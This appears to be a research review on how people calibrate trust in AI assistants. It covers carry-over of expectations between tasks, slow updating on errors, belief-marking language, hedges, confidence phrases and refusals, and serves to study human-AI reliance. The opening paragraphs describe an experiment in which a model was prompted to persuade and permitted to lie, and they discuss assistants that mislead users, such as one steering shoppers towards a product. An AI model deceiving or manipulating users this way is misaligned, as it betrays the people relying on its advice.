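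The two explanations call for different responses. An assistant that makes honest mistakes about probability may still be excellent on chemistry, but one that is trying to mislead is dangerous wherever it has a reason to, even if its record on other questions is good. A shop's assistant, for example, might be accurate about delivery times and still steer customers towards a particular product. The students can hardly be blamed for missing this distinction, because the researchers had told them only that the adviser might not always be correct, and a series of wrong answers looks much the same either way.

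The instruction to persuade also makes it harder to apply these results to ordinary assistants. The prompt allowed the model to lie, told it to build rapport and forbade it to change its position. An ordinary assistant that doesn't know an answer might hedge, decline to answer or give a weak explanation, and any of these could warn the user. The experiments found a lack of learning without feedback when the assistant argued equally hard whether it was right or wrong, so this result is weak evidence about an assistant whose wording varies with its knowledge.

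However, ordinary errors aren't obviously easier to spot. Jones and colleagues point out that an assistant might be more convincing when it picks its own position or makes a mistake by accident. The high persuasion rates are less likely to carry over to everyday use, partly because the students had no financial reason to get the answer right. They also had just five short conversations in one sitting, while everyday use extends over months.

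### Expectations carried over from other tasks

People usually have expectations of an assistant before they use it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how well they and a partner had done. Without feedback, people thought an AI partner had scored 3.0 points more than they had themselves, but a human partner only 0.8 more. With feedback, people adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, but after 16 sets they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate human.

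People also expected the AI's performance to vary less than a person's would across art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Someone who assumes this will treat success on one topic as good evidence about all the others.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how people's beliefs about an AI's ability carry over from one task to the next. Their 240 participants used what appeared to be a single AI system for three tasks, in varying order. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. For each of the ten questions in a task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, saw the correct answer and then estimated the AI's chance of getting the next question right.

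Participants carried part of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If one person ended a task with a belief 10 points higher than another's, they tended to begin the next task 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions thinking the AI was 90% accurate would start the grammar task about 9 to 12 points above someone who had finished at 60%, even though the AI got most of the grammar questions wrong.

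General optimism about AI might explain some of this, since it would raise a person's estimates in every task. Initial estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. But when Biswas and colleagues left participants' stated beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted their initial estimates in the next one. Optimism can't explain that, because the order of the tasks was random.

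Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of expectations from one task to another as irrational, which seems too strict. Some systems are better than others overall, so it is reasonable to expect somewhat more of a system on one task when it has just done very well on another. Carry-over becomes a problem when people give the earlier task too much weight or are slow to correct their expectations afterwards.

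### Updating at half speed

Biswas and colleagues compared the speed of correction with Bayesian updating, the standard account of how a rational person combines an existing belief with new evidence. In the version they used, the existing belief, or prior, works like a number of successes and failures that the person has already seen. New results simply add to the count:

**updated belief = (prior successes + new successes) ÷ (all prior and new trials)**

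Suppose a user's experience with other tasks gives them a prior equivalent to 8 successes and 2 failures, so they expect the assistant to be right 80% of the time. On a new kind of question, the assistant gets only 2 out of 6 right. The updated belief is (8 + 2) ÷ (10 + 6) = 10 ÷ 16, or 62.5%. The new results alone would suggest 33%, but the prior carries the weight of ten trials and the new evidence only six. The order of the results doesn't affect the final belief.

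The size of the prior matters as much as its average. A user whose 80% came from 80 successes and 20 failures would end up at 82 ÷ 106, or about 77%. To estimate how firmly each participant held their prior, the researchers asked what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right, and if it was wrong. One wrong answer should lower the belief to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%, for a prior of 8 and 2, but only to 79% for a prior of 80 and 20.

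Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the calculation required. In the example, a person who updates half as much would lower their estimate from 80% to about 71% instead of 62.5%. If the assistant's accuracy on these questions is 33%, that person still overestimates it by nearly 40 points after seeing it fail four times out of six.

The figure of one half ranged only from 0.47 to 0.52 under several ways of handling the data. It depends, however, on people's answers to those hypothetical questions. If the answers were careless, the calculated Bayesian steps would contain errors, which would tend to make people look less responsive than they were. Still, slow updating fits earlier research on how people revise their beliefs. It also affected behaviour here, because participants who thought the AI more accurate were more likely to let it answer.

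Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also found that people responded only modestly to errors. They showed each of 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. At the success rates demonstrated, a chance to use the tool would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, but the bids differed by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstration regardless of how many errors they saw.

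The difficulty of the diagrams the tool got wrong made no significant difference to the bids, although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more. People seem to have paid more attention to how often the tool failed than to which diagrams it failed on.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examined how people generalise from a model's answers on some questions to its ability on others. It found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can perform worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them, because their strengths and weaknesses don't follow the pattern people expect.

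### What a user needs in order to detect expertise

Users have to learn whether a fair number of an assistant's answers were right before they can tell if it is an expert. Suppose an assistant is either 90% accurate on one kind of question or just guessing between two options, and the user considers both equally likely. A right answer is 1.8 times as likely from the accurate assistant (0.9 ÷ 0.5), while a wrong one is 5 times as likely from the guessing one (0.5 ÷ 0.1). Five right answers in a row raise the odds that the assistant is accurate to about 19 to 1, but four right answers and one wrong one raise them to only about 2 to 1. The user has to repeat this for each kind of question, which requires telling the kinds apart and not applying the results for one to another. If the user updates their beliefs at half the Bayesian rate, this takes even longer.

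In some everyday uses, people can quickly find out whether the assistant was right. A programmer can run its code, and Biswas and colleagues mention form-filling and data cleaning as other tasks where errors soon show. But Jones and colleagues note that people mostly ask language models about things they don't already know. Feedback on financial or dietary advice may take years, and a failed job application may have had nothing to do with the assistant's help. Many historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

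A user in that position can check an answer's content only as far as their own knowledge goes, and their expectations probably come from other tasks. The assistant's wording is available from the first question and can change with every answer, but it can help the user only if it differs between right and wrong answers. Participants in Li and Steyvers's study initially assumed that a more confident AI was more likely to be right, and some learned otherwise only through feedback.

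## Embracing and distancing language in explanations

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the wording of an assistant's reasons changes how much people follow its advice. Suppose an assistant has identified a shape as a cup. In embracing language, the explanation might read "The assistant chose 'cup' because the shape has a handle." In distancing language, it might read "The assistant chose 'cup' because it thinks the shape has a handle." (Both sentences are invented, like the other examples about cups and trains below.)

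Both sentences give the same answer and the same reason. But someone who accepts the first accepts that the shape has a handle, while someone who accepts the second accepts only that the assistant thinks so. The same difference appears in everyday advice. "Take the 8:15, because the 8:40 isn't running" states a fact about the trains. Adding "I believe" after "because" turns the reason into a statement of belief, which the user may want to check.

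### Malle's theory of explanations

Zhang and colleagues based the distinction between embracing and distancing language on Bertram Malle's psychological theory of how people explain behaviour and on research into psychological distance.

Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, describe how people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes and intentional behaviour mostly by the person's reasons, the beliefs and desires the person acted on. If Anne is nervous because she wants to do well in a test, her wish is a cause, since she didn't decide to be nervous. If she studies all night because she wants to do well, the same wish is her reason.

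When people explain an action by giving the belief behind it, they can mark the belief with a verb such as "think" or leave the verb out. Asked why a woman went to a certain café, someone might answer "because she thinks they have the best cappuccino" or just "because they have the best cappuccino". Malle and colleagues stress that both answers express the same hypothesis about why she went. The wording shows the speaker's attitude to her opinion of the coffee. Leaving out "she thinks" endorses that opinion, while including it suggests that she might be wrong.

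This works for beliefs but not for desires. "I'm rushing because I want to be on time" and "I'm rushing to be on time" are so similar in English that the extra verb doesn't signal any distance.

The theory predicts that people will mark their own beliefs less often than other people's. In the first of six studies, 139 students recalled one occasion when they had explained their own behaviour and another when they had explained someone else's. They left unmarked about 83% of the beliefs they gave as reasons for their own behaviour and about 30% of those they gave for other people's. These percentages, calculated from the averages in the paper, rest on only about 34 behaviours. Across the first five studies, the unmarked share ranged from 73% to 89% for people's own behaviour and from 30% to 71% for other people's.

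Malle and colleagues give two explanations for this. The first is that someone who turns on a sprinkler thinks "the plants are dry", not "I believe the plants are dry", so they later mention only the plants. To explain why a neighbour did it, they have to think about what the neighbour believed, so they naturally use a verb such as "believe". The second explanation is that speakers add the verb on purpose, to distance themselves from a belief they doubt. The verb is therefore not always a sign of doubt, because the speaker may simply be describing what someone else thinks.

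These studies recorded how speakers explain behaviour but did not test whether listeners find a marked reason less convincing, which is what matters for an assistant's advice.

Research on psychological distance suggests another way the wording could work. Psychological distance is how remote something seems from a person's here and now, whether in time, in space, socially or because it is hypothetical. "The shape has a handle" directs the user's attention to the shape, while "The assistant thinks the shape has a handle" presents the handle as something another mind believes, which might make the handle seem less real.

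The two accounts may predict different results when people can see the handle for themselves. In that case, the wording should matter little if people simply infer that a marked reason is doubtful, but it might still matter if it makes the handle seem remote.

### Applying the theory to an assistant

Malle's theory is about explanations of actions, so applying it to an AI system means treating the system's guess as something it chose to do for a reason. *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) gives a test that shows where this works, which is to rephrase the explanation with the words "and that was her reason for choosing to". "The shape has a handle, and that was the assistant's reason for choosing 'cup'" sounds acceptable. "The assistant saw mostly cups in training, and that was its reason for choosing 'cup'" does not, because nobody supposes that the assistant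 weighed this fact when it guessed.

The training data may be the true cause of the guess. An explanation that mentions the training data doesn't give a reason, so it is neither embracing nor distancing in Malle's sense, but it could be more useful to someone deciding whether to follow the advice.

Who is speaking also matters. "The assistant thinks it has a handle" sounds like an observer's report, and an observer can easily doubt the belief they are reporting. An assistant that says "I think it has a handle" presents the belief as its own, so it can weaken its commitment to that belief but can't fully separate itself from it. Philosophers call the underlying puzzle Moore's paradox. It is absurd to say "It has no handle, but I believe it has one", even though both halves could be true.

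Speakers can fully distance themselves from beliefs they no longer hold. Malle and colleagues give the example "I only locked the door because I thought you had already left". An assistant does the same when it explains a mistake by saying "I chose 'cup' because I thought the shadow was a handle".

### Distancing, doubt and confidence

People easily confuse distancing with hedging, which expresses uncertainty. Readers can better tell them apart by asking whether the sentence would be false if the shape had no handle, and whether it mentions someone who holds the belief.

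| Sentence | False if there is no handle? | Mentions a believer? | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has a handle." | Yes | No | Embracing |
| "It obviously has a handle!" | Yes | No | Embracing, in an assertive tone |
| "The assistant knows it has a handle." | Yes | Yes | Embracing, despite the verb |
| "The assistant thinks it has a handle." | No | Yes | Distancing |
| "I believe it has a handle." | No | Yes | Distancing, but weaker |
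| "The assistant is certain it has a handle." | No | Yes | Distancing, with high confidence |
| "The assistant is 70% confident it has a handle." | No | Yes | Distancing, with numerical confidence |
| "There is a 70% chance it has a handle." | No | No | Numerical confidence only |
| "It may have a handle." | No | No | Hedge only |

"The assistant is certain it has a handle" combines distancing with great confidence. The assistant could be certain and wrong, so the sentence still presents the handle as a belief. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) sorts such phrases similarly, grouping "am certain" with "believe", "think" and "suppose", and putting "am confident" and percentages in a separate group. It is hard to guess whether users would be more likely to follow an assistant that says it is certain or one that simply states the fact. The word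 "certain" may reassure them or remind them that the claim could be doubted.

Counting mental state verbs isn't enough to tell whether an explanation uses embracing or distancing language. Nobody can know that a shape has a handle if it doesn't have one, so a speaker who says "The assistant knows it has a handle" endorses the assistant's belief. Malle lists "know" and "realize" as markers alongside "think" and "believe", which makes sense for recording whether a speaker mentioned a mental state. But a researcher who wrote distancing explanations from this list without regard to meaning would mix the two kinds of language.

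A speaker can also use words about knowledge without marking a reason as a belief. In Malle's scheme, "I didn't say anything because I didn't know the answer" is unmarked because the speaker's ignorance was itself the reason. Similarly, an assistant that says "I can't classify this shape because I don't know what the line on its side is" admits ignorance but doesn't distance itself from anything it has said.

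A hedge often applies to the answer, while embracing and distancing language apply to the reasons. For example, "I'm not sure it's a cup, but it has a handle" hedges the answer and embraces the reason. This might be the most accurate thing an assistant can say if it sees the handle clearly but knows that jugs have handles too.

In ordinary speech, attributing a claim to someone overlaps with expressing doubt about it, because "I think" often means "probably". An experiment that compared only "it has a handle" with "the assistant thinks it has a handle" could not show whether people were responding to the mention of a believer or to the hint of doubt. It would need a third version that expresses doubt without mentioning a believer, such as "it may have a handle".

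Unlike both, numerical confidence has a standard of accuracy. When an assistant says it is 70% confident, it should be right about 70% of the time. There is no such standard for when an assistant says it "thinks" something, so users can learn how reliable those answers are only by seeing how often they turn out to be correct.

### The second shape experiment

In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues studied how the two styles affect trust, reliance and team performance at different levels of complementary expertise. People agreed with the assistant more when it used embracing language and less when it used distancing language. The abstract published by the Toyota Research Institute describes these changes as increased and decreased reliance.

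Neither this abstract nor the lead researcher's project summary gives the number of participants, the exact wording of the explanations or the size of the effect. They also don't report how the wording affected trust or accuracy. The abstract mentions better team performance only in connection with people's ability to recognise where the assistant was an expert.

It is also unclear what "more" and "less" are relative to. If Zhang and colleagues compared the two styles only with each other, the rise and the fall are the same difference, and either style could have caused it. A group that received advice without explanations would help, since explanations can affect reliance whatever their style, as the highlighted words did in the hotel-review experiment.

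The most important omission is whether the effect depended on the assistant being right. The project summary suggests that wording can guide people to rely on an assistant according to the accuracy of its recommendations. A change in agreement doesn't establish this, because it also depends on whether the assistant is right when it uses each style.

Suppose people follow 70% of advice in embracing language and 50% of advice in distancing language, and nothing else affects whether they follow it. Their assistant is the fully complementary one from the earlier four-category example. When it disagrees with them, it is right nine times out of ten within its area of expertise and one time out of ten outside it. The table covers 100 disagreements within that area and 100 outside it, so 100 pieces of advice are right and 100 are wrong.

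| How the assistant words its reasons | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discernment | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always embracing | 70 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Always distancing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Embracing within its expertise, distancing outside it | 68 | 52 | 16 points | 116 |
| Distancing within its expertise, embracing outside it | 52 | 68 | −16 points | 84 |

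People respond to the wording in exactly the same way in every row. They agree with the assistant much more often in the first row than in the second, but they get no more answers right. A simple equation covers all four cases:

**discernment = (*e* − *d*) × (*a* − *b*)**

Here *e* is the share of advice in embracing language that people follow, and *d* is the same share for advice in distancing language. The assistant uses embracing language for a share *a* of its right advice and a share *b* of its wrong advice. In the third row, the result is (0.7 − 0.5) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16, or 16 points.

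Zhang and colleagues' result is evidence that *e* is greater than *d*. The second factor, *a* − *b*, depends on the assistant or its designers, not the user. In a laboratory, researchers who control where an assistant is an expert can make this factor as large as they like. Neither summary specifies whether the assistant's wording followed its expertise or whether each participant saw one style throughout.

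The equation doesn't account for people checking the reasons. If an assistant says that a shape has a handle, a user who can see that it doesn't has caught an error. "The assistant thinks it has a handle" is harder to refute by looking, so embracing language might make some mistakes more obvious. It might equally lead people to see a handle in an ambiguous bump. In either case, *e* would differ between right and wrong advice, and researchers would need to report the two rates separately to detect the difference.

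### From scripted explanations to conversation

Zhang and colleagues published their experiments in April 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants were probably less used to conversational assistants than people are now, with less chance to form a view of what "think" means in a machine's output.

A scripted explanation can also keep to one style, whereas a language model may give half a dozen reasons in one answer, some as facts and some as beliefs, then rephrase them all when the user objects. The user may pay more attention to the arguments than to the verbs that introduce them. Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded far more people than one-line hints did. If arguments have that much influence, adding "I think" to a few of them may make little difference.

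The wording could instead matter more in conversation, because people often can't check the reasons. Anyone can look for a handle on a shape, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may have only the assistant's wording to judge how well established its reasons are.

Conversational assistants usually call themselves "I", which may itself affect people's judgements. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) compared responses in which a system called itself "I" with responses in which it called itself "the system". Using "I" led people to rate the information as more accurate and less risky, but in only one context. Adding speech to the text also raised accuracy ratings.

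These are ratings, not behaviour, but they make it harder to apply the shape experiment to a chatbot. "The assistant thinks it has a handle" adds both a belief verb and a third-person reference to the assistant, neither of which is in "It has a handle". If the third person accounts for part of the effect, "I think it has a handle" might lower agreement by less. Moore's paradox is another reason to think so, because a speaker who says "I think" is still committed to the claim.

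Experiments with language models can also make greater agreement with the AI look like better judgement. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) examined the detail and confidence of an AI's responses in two tasks. In the fact-checking task, people agreed with the AI on an average of 63.3% of answers before seeing its response and 80.0% afterwards. The AI was always right, so their accuracy rose by the same amount. When people evaluated opinions in the other task, agreement rose from 50.0% to 65.2%.

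The two increases, of 16.7 and 15.2 points, are nearly the same size, even though the second task had no objectively correct answers. Much of the improvement in fact-checking may therefore have come from a general tendency to move towards the AI's position. An experiment in which the assistant is always right also can't detect overreliance, because any wording that raises agreement will appear to improve accuracy, and distancing language will appear harmful.

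In everyday use, a language model normally chooses its own wording, and it may not say "I believe" more often before its mistakes than before its correct answers. Models sometimes confuse belief with fact even when they read about someone else's beliefs. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* tested ten models on 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false. Each appeared in a sentence such as "I believe that X", followed by the question "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer here is yes whether or not X is true, but the models' accuracy often depended on the truth of X. Across 12 verbs and phrases, the average gap in accuracy ranged from 50 points in favour of true statements to 14 points in favour of false ones. The test covered users' beliefs rather than the models' own reasons, but the results make it harder to assume that models use belief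 verbs consistently.

A belief verb also conveys less if it appears everywhere. "She thought the plants were dry" suggests doubt partly because the speaker could have left out "she thought". If an assistant puts "I think" before every reason, *a* and *b* are both zero, and the phrase can't help anyone tell right advice from wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) matched the style of a language model's explanations to the model's confidence, which made people better at judging when its answers were right.

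## Expressions of uncertainty and refusals to answer

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it's a cup" always expresses doubt, which distancing language may not. The doubt is about one answer rather than the assistant's expertise in that kind of question. But a user who notices which questions the assistant hedges on may work out where it is weak.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the idea of a hedge to the linguist George Lakoff, who in 1973 described words that make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Language model researchers usually use "hedge" only for expressions of doubt, and call phrases such as "I'm certain" strengtheners.

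### What repeated hedges could teach

Suppose an assistant gets 90% of geography questions right but only 60% of tax questions. On both subjects, it hedges 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

| | Geography | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hedge | 16% | 34% |
| Hedged answers that are right | 56% | 18% |
| Unhedged answers that are right | 96% | 82% |

A user who never finds out which answers were right can still notice that the assistant hedges about twice as often on tax. Suppose the user knows how often the assistant hedges when it is right and when it is wrong, and at first considers 60% and 90% accuracy on tax equally likely. If the assistant hedges seven of its first 20 tax answers, the odds are about 8.5 to 1 that its accuracy is 60% rather than 90%. The user would learn this from fewer answers if told which ones were wrong, since eight wrong answers out of 20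 would raise the odds to about 500 to 1.

If an assistant hedges more often on tax than on geography, users can learn that its tax answers are less reliable, including the ones it doesn't hedge. But users would learn nothing from random hedging, because it would be equally common on both subjects. And if the developer made the assistant hedge every medical answer for legal reasons, it would seem weak on medicine even if it was excellent.

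### First-person and impersonal hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on hedges, in which 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. The first group saw the answers without hedges. For the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no assistant.

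| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the assistant's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in its answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that it is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use it (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

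Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement, confidence in the answers and willingness to use the assistant, and they raised people's accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. However, the two kinds of hedge differed significantly only in their effect on willingness to use the assistant, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges make people more accurate than impersonal ones do.

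The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. People could not have become more accurate just by following hedged answers less often. They seem to have improved by checking the answers themselves. When an answer was hedged, people in the first-person group said they had relied on it 57% of the time and used their own web search 34% of the time. When it was unhedged, the figures were 73% and 23%.

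Kim and colleagues also found that, in the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92% to 89% when the assistant was right and raised it from 44% to 52% when it was wrong. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered accuracy from 95% to 83% when the assistant was right and raised it from 33% to 48% when it was wrong. Both kinds of hedge helped more than they hurt, but only because the assistant was wrong half the time. If people reacted in the same way to a better assistant, random hedges would do more harm than good once it was right about 74% of the time for first-person hedges, or about 57% for impersonal ones.

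Hedges also seem to have affected how people treated unhedged answers. The first-person group was almost as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), and was more accurate on both than the group that saw no hedges. The comparison is rough because the percentages come from different statistical models, but it suggests that seeing some hedges made people more careful with all of the assistant's answers.

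The two groups also explained the hedges differently. About 21% of the first-person group attributed them to the assistant's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52%, compared with 41%). This fits the wording, since "I'm not sure" describes the assistant and "it's not clear" describes the question. Users may therefore learn more about where the assistant is weak from first-person hedges, and may take impersonal ones to mean that any adviser would struggle.

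Kim and colleagues report that, in shape experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people's reliance on an assistant called ShapeBot depended on whether its explanations used "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks", and on whether they used "thinks" or "knows".

Later work complicates the idea that showing uncertainty makes people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people a similar set of medical questions but replaced the hedges with numerical uncertainty scores. One group saw a score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step in the reasoning, and a third saw individual words shaded in red, with more uncertain words in a darker shade. A fourth group saw no scores.

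None of the scores made people more accurate. The three groups that saw them got 62–65% of the questions right, compared with 66% for the group that didn't. Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step did not change agreement, but people who saw them clicked on links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%.

Hedges had prompted people to look for better evidence, but people shown step-by-step scores seem to have relied on the scores instead. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the scores alone. That would be reasonable if the scores were accurate, but language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The two experiments also used different models and participants, so the use of scores instead of words may not fully explain the different results.

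### The same phrase in different settings

A designer might match an assistant's phrases to its chance of being right, so that it says "I'm certain" at 95%, "I'm pretty sure" at 75% and "it could be" at 40%. This would work only if people responded to each phrase in roughly the same way in every context.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, tested this with a trivia game. Players saw a question and the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, for no points. Because the answer was hidden, players had to decide based on the wording, the subject and what they thought of the agent. The game therefore measures how much players rely on the agent, but not how well they can tell right answers from wrong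 ones.

Each of the three experiments had 50 participants. The first added greetings to half of one agent's replies. The greetings made the agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by only 1.7 percentage points on average. "I'm happy to help!" raised it by 2.9 points. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance between users who differed in how competent they thought the agent was. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a greeting can raise reliance by 30%.

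The second experiment varied how confident the agent usually was. Players answered the same 30 geography questions with two agents. One mixed moderate phrases with very confident ones, and the other mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. The third experiment varied the subject of the questions. The table shows how often players relied on each kind of phrase.

| Setting | Confident ("I'm certain it's") | Moderate ("I believe it's") | Doubtful ("It could be") |
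|---|---|---|---|
| Usually confident agent | 95.2% | 52.4% | – |
| Usually doubtful agent | – | 57.4% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 90.1% | 58.5% | 14.6% |
| World religion | 83.9% | 51.0% | 6.8% |
| Law | 83.3% | 49.6% | 7.3% |

Players relied on moderate phrases about five points more when the usually doubtful agent used them. The effect was larger for "I'm pretty sure it's", which they relied on 20% more often, and "I think it's", which they relied on 18% more often. People apparently judge a phrase against the others that an agent uses, so "I'm pretty sure" sounds more confident from an agent that usually says "it could be" than from one that is usually certain.

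Players nevertheless rated the doubtful agent less competent than the confident one (2.45 out of 5 compared with 3.35), and fewer wanted to work with it again (40% compared with 74%). Since they never saw either agent's answers, they must have formed these opinions largely from the wording. This is some of the best evidence that repeated hedges affect people's judgement of an assistant's expertise. The ratings don't show whether that judgement is correct, because an agent's confidence may not match its accuracy.

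The effect of a phrase also depended on the subject. Players relied on "I would say it's" 17% more often in mathematics than in world religion. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation. If so, users interpret an assistant's wording according to how expert they already think it is in the subject.

These results are a problem for any fixed dictionary of confidence phrases, because people might follow "I'm pretty sure" more often from one assistant than from another even if it were right 75% of the time from both. Using the dictionary would also change how people understood the phrases. An assistant would mostly say "I'm certain" on subjects it knew well, which would make "I'm pretty sure" sound weak there, and "it could be" on subjects it knew badly, which would make the same phrase sound strong. If people keep track of the assistant's wording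 separately for each subject, they might rely more on "I'm pretty sure" where the assistant knows less, even though those claims would be no more accurate there.

But in every setting, players relied on confident phrases at least 83% of the time, moderate ones 50% to 60% of the time and doubtful ones less than 15%. A rough three-level scale therefore seems workable, at least in English. Problems arise when a designer expects "I'm pretty sure" and "it's likely" to convey precise and different probabilities.

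A dictionary of hedges may also not carry over from one language to another. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used the same kind of game with bilingual people. The same participants were significantly more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers commonly use expressions like "I think" and "maybe" by default, so a hedge may signal less doubt to them. This resembles the result for the usually doubtful agent, except that here frequent hedging is a norm of the language rather than a habit of the agent.

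An answer with no expression of confidence also affects how much people rely on it. Rathi and colleagues point out that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on statements with phrases such as "I'm certain". A designer who adds hedges to some answers therefore has to consider what people will infer from the unhedged ones.

### Words and numbers

Percentages might avoid some of these problems, since 75% is the same number in every language. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) used words instead, although it calls them confidence scores. Italian phrases described a simulated AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, before and after seeing the AI's advice, which was right on ten of the puzzles.

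The researchers called the confidence calibrated when it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated when it was the other way round. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated confidence and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated confidence. Participants got no feedback and were not told which puzzles had calibrated confidence.

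The result shows that confidence labels can greatly affect whether advice helps. When people first gave a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, they usually accepted the AI's answer if it was labelled highly confident and usually rejected it if it was labelled only slightly confident. They were also more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one when the AI's answer was labelled highly confident. People benefited only where the labels matched the AI's accuracy.

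The comparison has some weaknesses. Participants in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so most people would not have had a correct answer to abandon because of bad advice. This may be why even miscalibrated confidence did not lower accuracy overall. All participants also saw the puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle had the same label for everyone, so differences between the puzzles could account for part of the effect.

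Fregosi and colleagues chose words rather than percentages partly because people disagree about percentages. One earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence, and another as medium. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they disagreed even about what a percentage measures. Some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean how much of the answer was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

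Most of these users still preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But in an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that percentages did very slightly worse than words on one measure, how much people said they initially trusted a chatbot. Each person saw a screenshot of one answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw "high" or "low" confidence labels, and others saw 85% or 30%.

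Across all the formats that expressed confidence, people rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 and 3.62 out of 5). Once they learned whether the answer was right, the format no longer made a significant difference to trust. Correctness mattered far more, with trust falling by an average of 1.4 points after a wrong answer and rising by about 0.5 after a right one.

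This large experiment measured people's impressions of one screenshot, not whether they followed advice. It also provides little evidence about wording in the body of an answer, because the group that saw confident or doubtful language also saw icons for sources. It therefore doesn't show that words are better than numbers. The medical experiment with uncertainty scores is stronger evidence against using numbers, because it measured behaviour and found no gain in accuracy. Percentages did help people in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment, but those people had 50 rounds of feedback to learn how reliable the percentages were.

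Explaining an AI system's uncertainty may not change how much people rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their decisions when the system was more certain, but explanations of its uncertainty did not significantly change their confidence or how much they said they relied on the system.

### Refusing to answer

An assistant can also withhold its answer, which researchers call abstention. This protects users from answers that are probably wrong, but it also deprives them of some that are right. Refusing makes more sense in subjects where the assistant is weak. If the assistant in the earlier example refused whenever it would have hedged, 18% of the tax answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 56% of the geography answers.

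Assistants that always answer may discourage people from admitting ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With access to the AI, people almost stopped saying they didn't know. They answered more questions but were correct about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made them admit ignorance more often, though still far less often than people without the AI.

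It is unsurprising that accuracy fell when all the advice was wrong, and an ordinary assistant would reduce it less. It is more worrying that people stopped saying "I don't know", because someone who never suspends judgement has no reason to look for a better source.

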